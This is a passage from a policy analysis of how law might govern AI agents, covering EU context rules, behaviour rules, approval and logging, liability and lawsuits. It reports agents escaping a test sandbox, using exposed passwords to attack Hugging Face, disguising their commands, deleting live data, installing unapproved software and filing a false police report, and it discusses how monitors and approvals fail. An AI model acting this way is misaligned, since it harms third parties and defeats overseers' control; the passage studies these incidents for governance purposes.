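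Under the draft guidelines, makers can also easily avoid the high-risk duties by ruling out every use in Annex III. This protects job applicants only if employers read the exclusion and obey it. Lawmakers could instead require the agent to refuse to rank applicants unless its maker had met the high-risk requirements. That would be a behaviour rule triggered by context, and it would work even if an employer had never opened the terms of service.

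### Fixed products and changing agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's method suits products whose risks are largely settled when they go on sale. A credit-scoring model does one job, so its maker can test it on past loans and publish the results. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings. The customer can change all of these after buying it, so the risks can grow without any new duty applying.

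The same problem affects the requirements for systems that do count as high-risk. Providers have to declare how accurate their systems are, but accuracy assumes there is a right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so nobody can say that one allocation is correct.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when several companies contribute to an agent. A firm that makes a tool for agents may be neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act, even if its tool is what makes the agent dangerous. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help it needs, but this rule doesn't cover people who offer tools to the public under an open-source licence.

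Defenders of the Act can point out that it allows for some change. Providers of high-risk systems must keep managing risks after the sale, and the Commission reviews the list of uses every year and can add to it. But the continuing duties apply only to systems that are already high-risk, and adding uses to the list doesn't help when the danger comes from a new tool.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 support the critique. The Replit agent was used to write software and the other agents were used to test hacking skills, and Annex III lists neither use. The high-risk duties would therefore not have covered these agents, even if the duties had been in force and had bound every organisation involved, and even without the Act's exemption for research.

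Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that regulators should pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what agents do. They also recommend drawing on existing law, such as contract law and financial regulation, and giving regulators an ongoing view of how agents behave instead of occasional reports. Lawmakers could do much of this without giving up the list of sensitive uses. For example, they could require a hospital to reassess its agent's risks whenever it gives the agent a significant new permission.

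### Singapore, Australia and China

Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, from IMDA, treats the setting as one risk factor among several. Under the framework, organisations should consider how much error a use can tolerate, what data the agent can access and whether people can reverse its actions. The deployer makes this assessment, so it can account for the tools it has connected, which an EU provider may not know about. However, nobody can fine an organisation for ignoring the framework, because it is voluntary.

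The Australian government's August 2026 report on multi-agent systems uses "context" in a different sense. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the interacting agents have, rather than by sector. They distinguish three tiers:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs its own system for processing claims.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations use agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace.
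- **Open environments:** agents meet on the public internet, where no central authority governs them.

An insurer's claims agent might do the same work in all three tiers, but the insurer's power to fix problems would differ greatly. In its own system, the insurer could stop every agent involved. On the open internet, it could stop only its own agents and would have to rely on other organisations and public infrastructure for the rest. Under the EU Act, the agent's classification would depend on its purpose, so this difference would matter much less.

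Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but their tiers show something that a list of sectors leaves out. The tiers are limited, however, because an agent can move between them during a task. AISI controlled every agent in its July tests, but some went on to create accounts and approach strangers on public websites.

China has taken a blunter approach to OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into an agent, often with broad access to the user's files and accounts. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing the software on office computers, citing security risks.

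A restriction like this depends on where the agent runs, whatever the user wants it to do. It would stop a civil servant from using OpenClaw to book a meeting room, but not a private citizen from giving it access to a personal bank account. The restriction is easy to understand and doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour, but the organisations it covers also lose the software's harmless uses.

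### Regulating use instead of development

Some people want rules on the use of AI to replace rules on its development. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compares AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thinks the law should regulate the applications rather than the underlying technology. IBM made a similar case to the US Senate in 2023, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has also called for regulating use rather than development. Both companies stand to gain from lighter rules on developers.

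Deployment context was an issue in the debate over SB 1047, a California AI bill. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million, to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous.

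A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of how people use a model. SB 53 is milder, so his two decisions may be consistent. They suggest he objected less to the compute threshold than to the duties SB 1047 attached to it.

Ng's comparison holds for a model that stays within its application. But unlike a motor in a blender, an agent can sometimes leave the system it was built into. Developers also run agents before they release a model, so the line between development and use isn't always clear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were being used only to test models during development.

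### What context rules do well

Agents can cause some serious harms without being highly capable or disobeying instructions. For example, an agent running on a small, cheap model can rank job applicants unfairly while doing what it was told. A capability rule would miss this because the model is too weak, and a behaviour rule might miss it because ranking a list is an ordinary action. A deployment-context rule can cover it because lawmakers know that unfair rankings are particularly damaging in recruitment.

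Another advantage is that existing regulators know their sectors. A medicines regulator knows which dosing errors can kill, and a banking supervisor already has the power to inspect banks. The EU makes some use of this expertise. Its July regulation moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime and into machinery law, which will get its own requirements for AI. The regulation also lets the Commission limit the Act's duties for other products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

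However, few people are experts in both a particular sector and AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many tasks. METR had 30 people working almost entirely on what agents can do. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earned between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. If the AI Office struggles to hire experts at these salaries, dozens of national and sector regulators are likely to struggle too. One solution would be for a central body to test agents and for sector regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable in their field.

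Rules based on deployment context also leave low-risk uses free of extra requirements. If an agent loses a hobbyist's stamp catalogue, the harm is small, so the law has little reason to demand a risk assessment before the agent is used. This saves effort for businesses and for regulators, who can concentrate on hospitals, courts and banks.

### An agent can leave its context

Anyone classifying the agents that attacked Hugging Face by their setting would have called it a closed test, because OpenAI had put them in one.

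Supporters of context rules can reply that the law could require deployers to keep an agent in its approved setting, much as regulators approve driverless cars for particular operating conditions. This would work well for agents that need little access. For example, an employer could give a recruitment agent only the applicants' files and block its other connections. The requirement would work less well for an agent with a web browser, whose setting is potentially the whole internet. It also depends on effective barriers, and OpenAI's failed against highly skilled agents. Deployers of such agents would need stronger barriers than a sector regulator might think to require.

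### General agents have no single purpose

The draft EU guidelines address this objection by presuming that a general-purpose system is meant for high-risk uses unless its maker clearly excludes them. This closes a loophole but weakens one of the best arguments for context rules. The maker of a general office agent would have to either meet the high-risk requirements, even if nearly all its customers only wanted help with spreadsheets, or exclude the sensitive uses. If it excluded them, hospitals and schools would lose a useful product or use it against the maker's instructions.

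A better model may be the EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Even a provider that never intended its system for this purpose breaks the ban if the system's design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them.

Lawmakers could use the same test for agents. The provider of a coding agent would then need reasonable safeguards against deleting live data, whether it sold the agent to hospitals or to hobbyists. Since the Replit incident, a provider would struggle to argue that such a deletion was unforeseeable. The test would be less useful against new kinds of failure. Before July 2026, few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise an attack through a message board.

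### Harm to people who never chose the agent

Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test and had not agreed to take part. Rules on how a company uses an agent may do little to protect outsiders like this, because the risk to them doesn't depend on the company's sector or the agent's official purpose.

This objection is too broad, because context rules often exist to protect outsiders. Job applicants don't choose the employer's software, and asylum seekers don't choose the government's. The EU Act protects them because lawmakers could foresee that a recruitment agent would affect applicants. Nobody could have foreseen from the purpose of OpenAI's test that it would affect Hugging Face in particular. Context rules can therefore protect outsiders whom an agent's job obviously affects, but they are much less reliable for strangers whom the agent affects by accident.

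Protecting those strangers may require shared infrastructure that no single deployer can provide. Reid and colleagues note that standards for identifying agents, for example, are missing. If the agents at Hugging Face had carried a reliable label, the company could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it detected the attack. But a label helps only if an agent can't remove it, and some of OpenAI's agents had already experimented with disguising which commands they ran.

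## Can the law say what agents may and may not do?

Rules about the purpose or setting of OpenAI's test would have done little to protect Hugging Face. A rule on behaviour, such as a ban on entering a computer system without its owner's consent, would have applied to the agents in that test as much as to any others.

The main argument for behaviour rules is that harm comes from what agents do. A model that only summarises memos harms nobody, even if it has the skills to rob a bank, while a much less skilled model can do serious damage, as Replit's agent did. Tsipursky's argument that permissions are easier to observe than intelligence also supports these rules.

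Lawmakers can write behaviour rules in at least four forms, and a single law could use all of them.

| Form | Possible wording | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | An agent must not enter a computer system without the owner's consent | Compare the system's login records with the owner's list of approved users |
| Permission tier | A company whose agent can change live data must keep a tested backup | List the agent's accounts and passwords, then try to restore the backup |
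| Approval | An agent must not delete records until a named person approves | Tell the agent to delete test records and see whether the software waits |
| Identification and logging | Every agent must carry an identifier, and its deployer must log its actions | Pick an action and try to trace it to an agent and a company |

### Forbidden acts

*SkillHarness* (2026), a paper on making computer-using agents safer, includes several bans written for agents that use GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. One forbids agents to delete any project, and another forbids them to make a coworker a project owner without authorisation. An inspector can check the service's own records for deleted projects, but checking whether an agent was authorised to add an owner also requires a record of what people had allowed it to do.

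A ban on unauthorised access needs a careful definition of "authorised". If the law counted anyone with a working password as authorised, an agent could lawfully use any password that someone had left exposed online. A better definition would be access that the system's owner has agreed to.

Self-copying is another common candidate for a ban. In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The words "able to" make this a rule on capability rather than behaviour, because a model would break it by having the skill, even if it never copied itself.

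A complete ban on copying would outlaw many ordinary products, since agents often start other agents to help with part of a task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes registering every copy or helper agent the moment it is created, and making unregistered copying illegal. People would decide in advance which copying to allow, because agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to consider each case. If an agent began copying itself unexpectedly, software would reduce its permissions, even if it had not yet broken a specific rule.

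An inspector could compare the register with the agents actually running, but wouldn't see a copy on a stranger's computer. The proposal partly addresses this by allowing rules that require registered agents to report any unregistered agent they encounter. That would hinder an unregistered copy that needed other agents' help, but wouldn't stop it from running.

### Safeguards that rise with access

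In an article published by Common Dreams, Tsipursky proposes tying safeguards to an agent's authority. An assistant that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent that can log in to live systems, run code or make purchases would need limited credentials, strict logs, human approval for high-impact actions, a reliable means of shutdown, and rate limits, which cap how much it can do in a given time. Rate limits help even against failures that nobody predicted, because if an agent can delete only ten records an hour, people have time to notice that something is wrong.

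The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, by Khoo and colleagues in Singapore, gives organisations a method for choosing safeguards. An organisation lists the actions its system can take, such as making payments, publishing official statements or changing system settings. It then considers whether each action could go wrong because the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it or a tool malfunctions. It records the risks in a register and chooses technical controls for each. For instance, an agent that manages data might overload a database with repeated queries, so the organisation could cap their number.

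The framework sorts controls into three levels of importance and treats the most basic level as mandatory. Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation adopts several controls. They also let organisations decide which risks belong in the register, which is reasonable for a guide but would be a weakness in a law. A regulator could require every deployer to keep a register, and inspect the registers of companies whose agents have the most access.

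A system of tiers can miss dangerous combinations if it grades permissions one at a time. Many agents read customer files and many send emails, but an agent that can do both could email the files to a stranger. Inspectors would also have to look beyond the official list of permissions, because a shared password can give an agent access that isn't listed.

### Approval before irreversible acts

Lawmakers writing an approval rule have to decide which actions are serious enough to interrupt someone's work. Payments and deletions are obvious candidates. Emails are harder, because nobody can reliably take one back, but an email assistant that asked before sending each message would save its user little time. A sensible compromise might be to require approval only for emails to new recipients or with attachments.

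The rule also has to work on the screen where people give their approval. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose regulating that screen, much as laws already require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button. They studied 22 agent systems and identified six design features that regulators could require. One lets users write their own rules about when an agent must ask, overriding any setting that lets it approve its own actions. Another is "watch mode", in which the user has to supervise the agent directly while it works with sensitive information, such as on a bank's website. A third lets users interrupt an agent or take over from it.

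Many developers already offer such features because they make agents easier to use. Feng and colleagues still see a reason to require them, since a developer might remove a safeguard that slowed customers down. They would start with the features developers have least reason to offer. For example, few products let users see whether an agent's sealed-off environment shows signs of leaking.

Government testers could check features such as a stop button by using them. They could press the button halfway through a payment and see whether the agent cancels the payment, completes it or leaves it in an uncertain state. This is much easier than estimating how often the agent would make a bad payment.

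### Knowing which agent did what

When several agents and employees share one account, the records may show only that someone using the account deleted a table. Giving each agent its own identifier solves this problem, as long as the software attaches the identifier and the agent can't change it.

Engineers can make a log hard to alter unnoticed by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate all the later codes, and an inspector who has kept a copy of a recent code will notice the change. The codes protect existing entries but don't ensure that they were true when recorded, so it is safer for the database to record a deletion than for the agent to report it.

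The Stop Rogue AI Act would promote both identification and logging. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in September 2026. According to Gottheimer's office, its standards would cover inventories, tamper-proof logs, and ways to verify who built and operates an agent without relying on the vendor's word. They would also cover how to detect agents acting outside their approved limits and how to withdraw an agent's access at any time.

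The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year after it became law to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, Axios reports. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. This could influence the wider market, because a company that changes its product for the government may sell the same version to everyone. But a hospital or an online shop could still run agents without an inventory or a log.

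Even for organisations that followed them, the standards would mostly help with finding and stopping an agent that had already begun to misbehave. But an agent can delete a database in seconds, before anyone reads an alert. The bill's supporters include the Alliance for Secure AI and two companies that sell network security products, Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which could gain customers from it.

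### Senator Warner's bill on consumer agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act combines several kinds of rule on behaviour, but covers only agents that act for consumers online, for example by shopping or managing accounts. A discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), came out in June, and his office announced the bill on 21 July as part of a wider package on AI (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026).

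Under the draft, online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let people's agents use the platform on the same terms as the people themselves. Companies offering the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Their agents would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep real-time records of what they did. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, and the other agent would then have the same duties. Users could not waive these protections.

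The FTC could remove companies from its register if their agents broke the rules, and each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines were set. The checks before an agent starts work are weaker. The FTC could let companies register by vouching for themselves, and it or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. An agent might therefore spend people's money for months before anyone examined it. The draft also lets users tell an agent to delete its records, which protects their privacy but could destroy evidence they need in a later dispute.

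The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. It expects consumer agents to enter through a separate interface, where platforms can apply special security rules. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. For example, an agent asked for "a good hotel in New York" might book a far more expensive room than the user expected.

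Goodman (2026), a law professor, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the tools needed to check some of these duties don't yet exist. If an agent buys the more expensive of two kettles, it may have misjudged what the customer wanted or it may have favoured the seller. Nobody can reliably tell which from the agent's own account of its reasoning. Goodman doesn't think this defeats the bill, because legal duties can push companies to develop better tools if regulators can press them to. In the meantime, requiring records of what an agent bought and what alternatives it saw would be more realistic than requiring records of why it made its choice.

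### Agents built to obey the law

Lawmakers could also require agents to obey existing laws, which would save them from writing a new list of rules. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes placing legal duties on AI agents as broad as those that apply to people, and requiring developers to design agents that rigorously obey them. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones, as Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* explains. The workshop's version of the policy would apply only in certain settings.

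The part about illegal means is particularly relevant to the known incidents. OpenAI's agents had a lawful task, and nobody ordered them to attack Hugging Face. An agent that reliably obeyed the law against hacking would have given up the task instead.

Existing law also covers many acts that someone writing a new list would forget, such as the onion contract that Claudius nearly signed. But to refuse that contract, an agent would have to look up the law at the right moment and be willing to follow it.

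An agent can't have legal duties unless the law recognises it in some way. One proposal would make agents "legal actors" but not legal persons, so they could have duties without the full rights of a person or company. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Hernandez Delgado examines this proposal and the technical limits on building such agents.

The technical problem is harder. A legislature can give an agent a legal duty, but the threat of prison doesn't deter an agent, so whether it complies depends on its training and safeguards. Tests before release can't easily show that it will almost never break the law. Laws also differ between countries and often require judgement. For example, whether an agent may legally copy a web page may depend on the country, the purpose and the site's terms. Refusing whenever it was uncertain would make the agent frustrating to use, but if it always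 guessed, it would sometimes break the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is therefore more convincing for clear and serious crimes, such as fraud and hacking, than for the law as a whole. It would usefully supplement a list of forbidden acts for such crimes, because it makes the developer responsible for teaching the agent to recognise new forms of them.

### Microsoft's draft code

Companies can also write behaviour rules for their own models. Microsoft AI, for example, published a detailed draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), for public consultation in September. According to a Ukrainian article by Sizov (2026), *Microsoft Orders Its AI Models Not to Hack Systems or Deceive People*, the code's "absolute limits" include a ban on cyberattacks, and the code takes priority over a user's wishes and any particular task. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its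 AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the code also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

A model that puts the code of conduct above its task should accept failure when it has no permitted way to succeed, which is the problem OpenAI's agents faced. The ban on cyberattacks requires more judgement, because security staff need help with similar work. *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that the code of conduct separates defensive research from the ability to carry out real attacks. The same program can serve either purpose, so the model may have to judge who is asking and why.

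A private code can be more detailed than a statute, and its author can update it faster. Microsoft can also train its models to follow the code, which no legislature can do. But the company can weaken the code whenever it likes. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the code covers Microsoft's own models but not other developers' models that the company hosts for customers. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is meant to guide model development from 2027. There is therefore no record yet of how well it works. Lawmakers could make codes like this more dependable by requiring companies to follow what they publish, as California does with safety frameworks.

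### Acts that nobody foresaw

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) is a case study of an agent that exceeded its authority after reading routine material, although nobody was trying to manipulate it. Its instructions required it to ask before sending emails, posting publicly or doing anything it was uncertain about, but also to be resourceful before asking. They had no rule on installing software, which the study treats as a gap in the safeguards. The instruction about uncertainty might have covered installation, but only if the agent recognised that it was uncertain.

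A longer list would not completely solve this. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a gatekeeper that examines programs written by an AI assistant before they run. The gatekeeper must reject any program that would ever open a safe, reveal a secret or fail to answer a request. A program that has run for an hour without answering might answer in the next minute or never, and waiting longer may not show which. The paper proves that no finite set of rules can certify every safe program, even if the rules and the available tools never change. A gatekeeper that never lets a dangerous program through must therefore reject some safe ones.

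Behaviour rules can still be useful despite this theorem. Lawmakers can accept that a rule will block some harmless actions, as they do with speed limits. The theorem is also about predicting everything a program will do, and many safeguards don't need to predict anything. A lock stops a program from opening the safe when it tries, whatever else it does. A company can require an answer within ten minutes and stop any program that misses the deadline.

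Rules can cover unforeseen acts by listing what an agent may do and blocking everything else. An agent with ten approved commands can't use an eleventh, even if nobody realised the eleventh was dangerous. This suits an agent that files invoices better than a research agent, whose owner can't list in advance everything the work will require.

Another way is to use a broad standard, such as the Warner draft's duty to act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person". This would cover overwriting records with blanks as well as deleting them, and courts have long applied similar standards to people. But a company may not know exactly what the standard requires until a regulator or court decides a case, and engineers can't make software reliably block imprudent actions in the way it can block deletions. It therefore makes sense to use specific rules for actions that software can stop, and a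 broad standard to judge the rest afterwards.

### Access that nobody granted

Permission rules assume that an agent has only the access people gave it, which was not true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The best solution is to enforce the limits outside the model, so that they hold even if the model doesn't follow them. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, would do this with "behaviour certificates". A developer or deployer lists what an agent may do, and separate software enforces the list while the agent runs. The certificate could make certain files read-only or allow only approved commands. It also makes inspection easier, because an inspector can read it and test whether the software enforces it.

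Limits imposed from outside an agent are only as strong as the software that enforces them. They are likely to hold against an agent that deletes things by mistake, since it isn't trying to get around them, but are less certain to hold against a highly capable agent that keeps trying. Lawmakers could require stronger barriers for agents built on more capable models, even when their official permissions are the same. That would require measuring capability, so rules based on permissions can't entirely replace rules based on capabilities.

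### Approval without attention

People often approve requests without reading them, as they do with cookie banners. Feng and colleagues warn that users in watch mode may become complacent, much as drivers of partly automated cars can stop paying attention even with their hands on the wheel. An agent might also word its requests in a way that nudges people towards approval.

The problem gets worse as agents get better. Suppose an agent drew serious warnings as rarely as GPT-6 Astra, about once in 1,600 tasks, and asked for approval once per task. A person reviewing 40 requests a day would see a serious one about every 40 working days. By then, they would have approved nearly 1,600 harmless requests and have little reason to expect the next one to be different.

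Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring approval less often. A reviewer who sees three requests a week is more likely to read them than one who sees 40 a day. Each request should also state the consequence plainly, for example "this will permanently delete 1,200 customer records". Software that can determine what the command does should write the request, rather than the agent. For the most serious actions, the law could require a second person's approval or a delay during which anyone can cancel.

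Regulators could also measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports test security staff by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans, and a company could mix fake dangerous requests into the real ones. If reviewers approved most of them, the company would know that its approval step offered little protection. Feng and colleagues recommend testing how interface rules affect real users, because well-meant rules can backfire.

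### A rule applied to the wrong facts

A model can accept a rule and still break it because it misunderstands its situation, as when Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation. Training the model to value the rule more may not help, because the model doesn't believe that the rule applies. Law-following agents have the same problem, since an agent that thinks a real company is imaginary can attack it without believing that it is committing a crime.

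Developers could train agents to follow certain rules even when their environment looks simulated. An agent would then refuse to publish malicious code unless an authorised person had confirmed that the target was part of a test. This would make some tests harder to run, because researchers sometimes need to see what a model can do when it attacks freely. Researchers could authorise these tests through a secure channel that the agent can't imitate, and specify which machines it may attack.

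Agents would still depend on people for accurate information. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions were wrong about internet access, so a rule for the testers would have been more useful than any rule for the agent. The law could require testers to check that a test environment is disconnected from the internet before they tell an agent that it is. An engineer can do that without knowing what the model believes.

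## What should the law do after an agent has caused harm?

Lawmakers were unlikely to write a rule against agents turning a software store into a message board before OpenAI's agents did it. A law that makes companies pay for the harm their agents cause doesn't need such a rule. Each company has to think about what could go wrong with its own agents, and a company whose agents harm nobody pays nothing. Duties to report incidents and emergency powers to stop an agent have a similar appeal, because they apply after something has happened and lawmakers don't have to predict it.

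### Suing over a break-in

Suppose a delivery company asks its office agent to find out why a supplier's shipments are late. The agent finds a password that someone accidentally posted online and uses it to enter an unrelated warehouse firm's server. Nobody told it to do this. The warehouse firm spends $200,000 investigating the break-in and restoring its data.

To win a negligence case, the warehouse firm must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A well-known American test treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the size of the loss multiplied by how much the precaution reduces the chance of it. If blocking unknown servers would have cost $1,000 and made the $200,000 loss one percentage point less likely, it would have saved $2,000 on average, so leaving it out was careless under this test.

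Nobody knows P very accurately for a rare failure, and the delivery company can argue that it could not have foreseen this failure. Each published incident, such as OpenAI's agents using exposed passwords in July 2026, weakens that argument. The warehouse firm may also have to show that the agent damaged its property, because courts often refuse to make a careless company pay for a stranger's purely financial losses.

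Under strict liability, the warehouse firm would not have to prove carelessness. US courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. It gives companies a reason to consider whether a task is worth running, as well as how carefully to run it. But companies would also pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and a judge may not consider an office agent dangerous enough for the rule to apply. The case is stronger for a cyberattack test with the filters switched off. A legislature could limit strict liability to activities like that, or copy the rule that employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work.

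Product liability applies to companies that supply a defective product. Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design, such as an agent that can use only the passwords its owner has given it, would have prevented the harm. The warehouse firm could then argue that the design was defective without proving what the maker's staff knew. However, courts disagree about whether software is a product. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product but compensates only individuals, so the warehouse firm could not use it. Product liability is also hard to apply to a model that its developer never supplied to anyone, like most of those that attacked Hugging Face.

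### Hacking laws and the missing intent

Laws against hacking mostly apply to people who act on purpose, so they are hard to use when an agent carries out a break-in. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. California's equivalent covers someone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes it to be accessed. The delivery company's staff did neither, and a prosecutor can't charge the agent.

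The same acts can therefore be a crime or not depending on what people intended. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute thought it would probably be a crime under the CFAA if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The CFAA also has a gap where an agent misuses access it is authorised to have. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, under a Supreme Court ruling, people exceed their authorised access if they take information from off-limits parts of a computer, but not if they take information they are allowed to obtain for an improper purpose. An agent with permission to read customer files would therefore probably not break this part of the law by reading them, even if it used them in a way its owner never wanted.

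A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't create a new right to sue. The warehouse firm would still have to prove carelessness, a defect or whatever else its claim requires, and the delivery company could still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. AB 316 is therefore most useful against a company whose best defence is that the agent acted on its own. It helps much less under a statute that requires the company to have known what was happening.

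### When several companies built the agent

In the example, one company trained the model, another built the agent, a third made the search tool that found the password, and the delivery company deployed the agent, whose request came from an employee. AB 316 prevents them from blaming the AI, but they can still blame one another. The model's developer can say that the agent's builder removed a safeguard, and the builder can say that the delivery company gave the agent too much access.

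Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objected that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

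In March 2026, a federal judge sided with Amazon and barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit then reversed the order on 4 August. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's finding that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies partly on the user's direction. The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the ruling, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

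The decision is narrower than it may sound. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court left open whether a developer could control an agent enough to have "accessed" another computer through it. The court also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. It left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since gone back to court and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

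Perplexity's assistant was doing what its users asked, so it made sense to treat the users as the ones accessing Amazon's website. That reasoning is hard to apply to an agent that breaks into a server its user never mentioned. If the developer did not "access" the server and the user did not intend to, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) might not make anyone responsible.

Lawmakers could help victims by letting them recover the whole loss from any company that was partly at fault, and leaving the companies to divide the bill among themselves. Victims would then not have to work out each company's share. Most would probably sue the developer, which usually has the most money, even when a careless deployer was mainly to blame. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers directly liable to third parties.

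### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the obvious company to sue OpenAI, but it had not sued when others began to in September. In July, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had instead asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had not agreed to either request at the time, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

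Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, accusing it of breaking the state's hacking law. LASST relies on AB 316 to block the defence that the agents acted alone. To meet the knowledge requirement, it argues that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it, as Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off the filters and give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. The warnings in May and June strengthen this argument, but OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it had ended.

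LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself. It argues that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the incident instead of doing other work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, including through agents. That wording might not cover another attack that OpenAI didn't know about, although OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance if it repeated the same test after the order. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

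State governments have fewer problems of this kind. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the company a public nuisance (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A public nuisance harms the community as a whole, so Bonta can sue whether or not Hugging Face does. He also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

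Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. California is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation. The total would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but $2.5 billion if it counted each person misled and there were a million of them. The penalty could therefore depend more on how the court counts violations than on how much damage the agents did.

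Other cases go beyond this attack. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a court order. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents such as a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. A judge who agreed would have to decide how much control is enough, which is much the same question Congress has not yet settled.

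### Which incidents must companies report?

Reporting rules let regulators learn about incidents even if nobody sues. They differ in what they cover and how quickly a company has to act.

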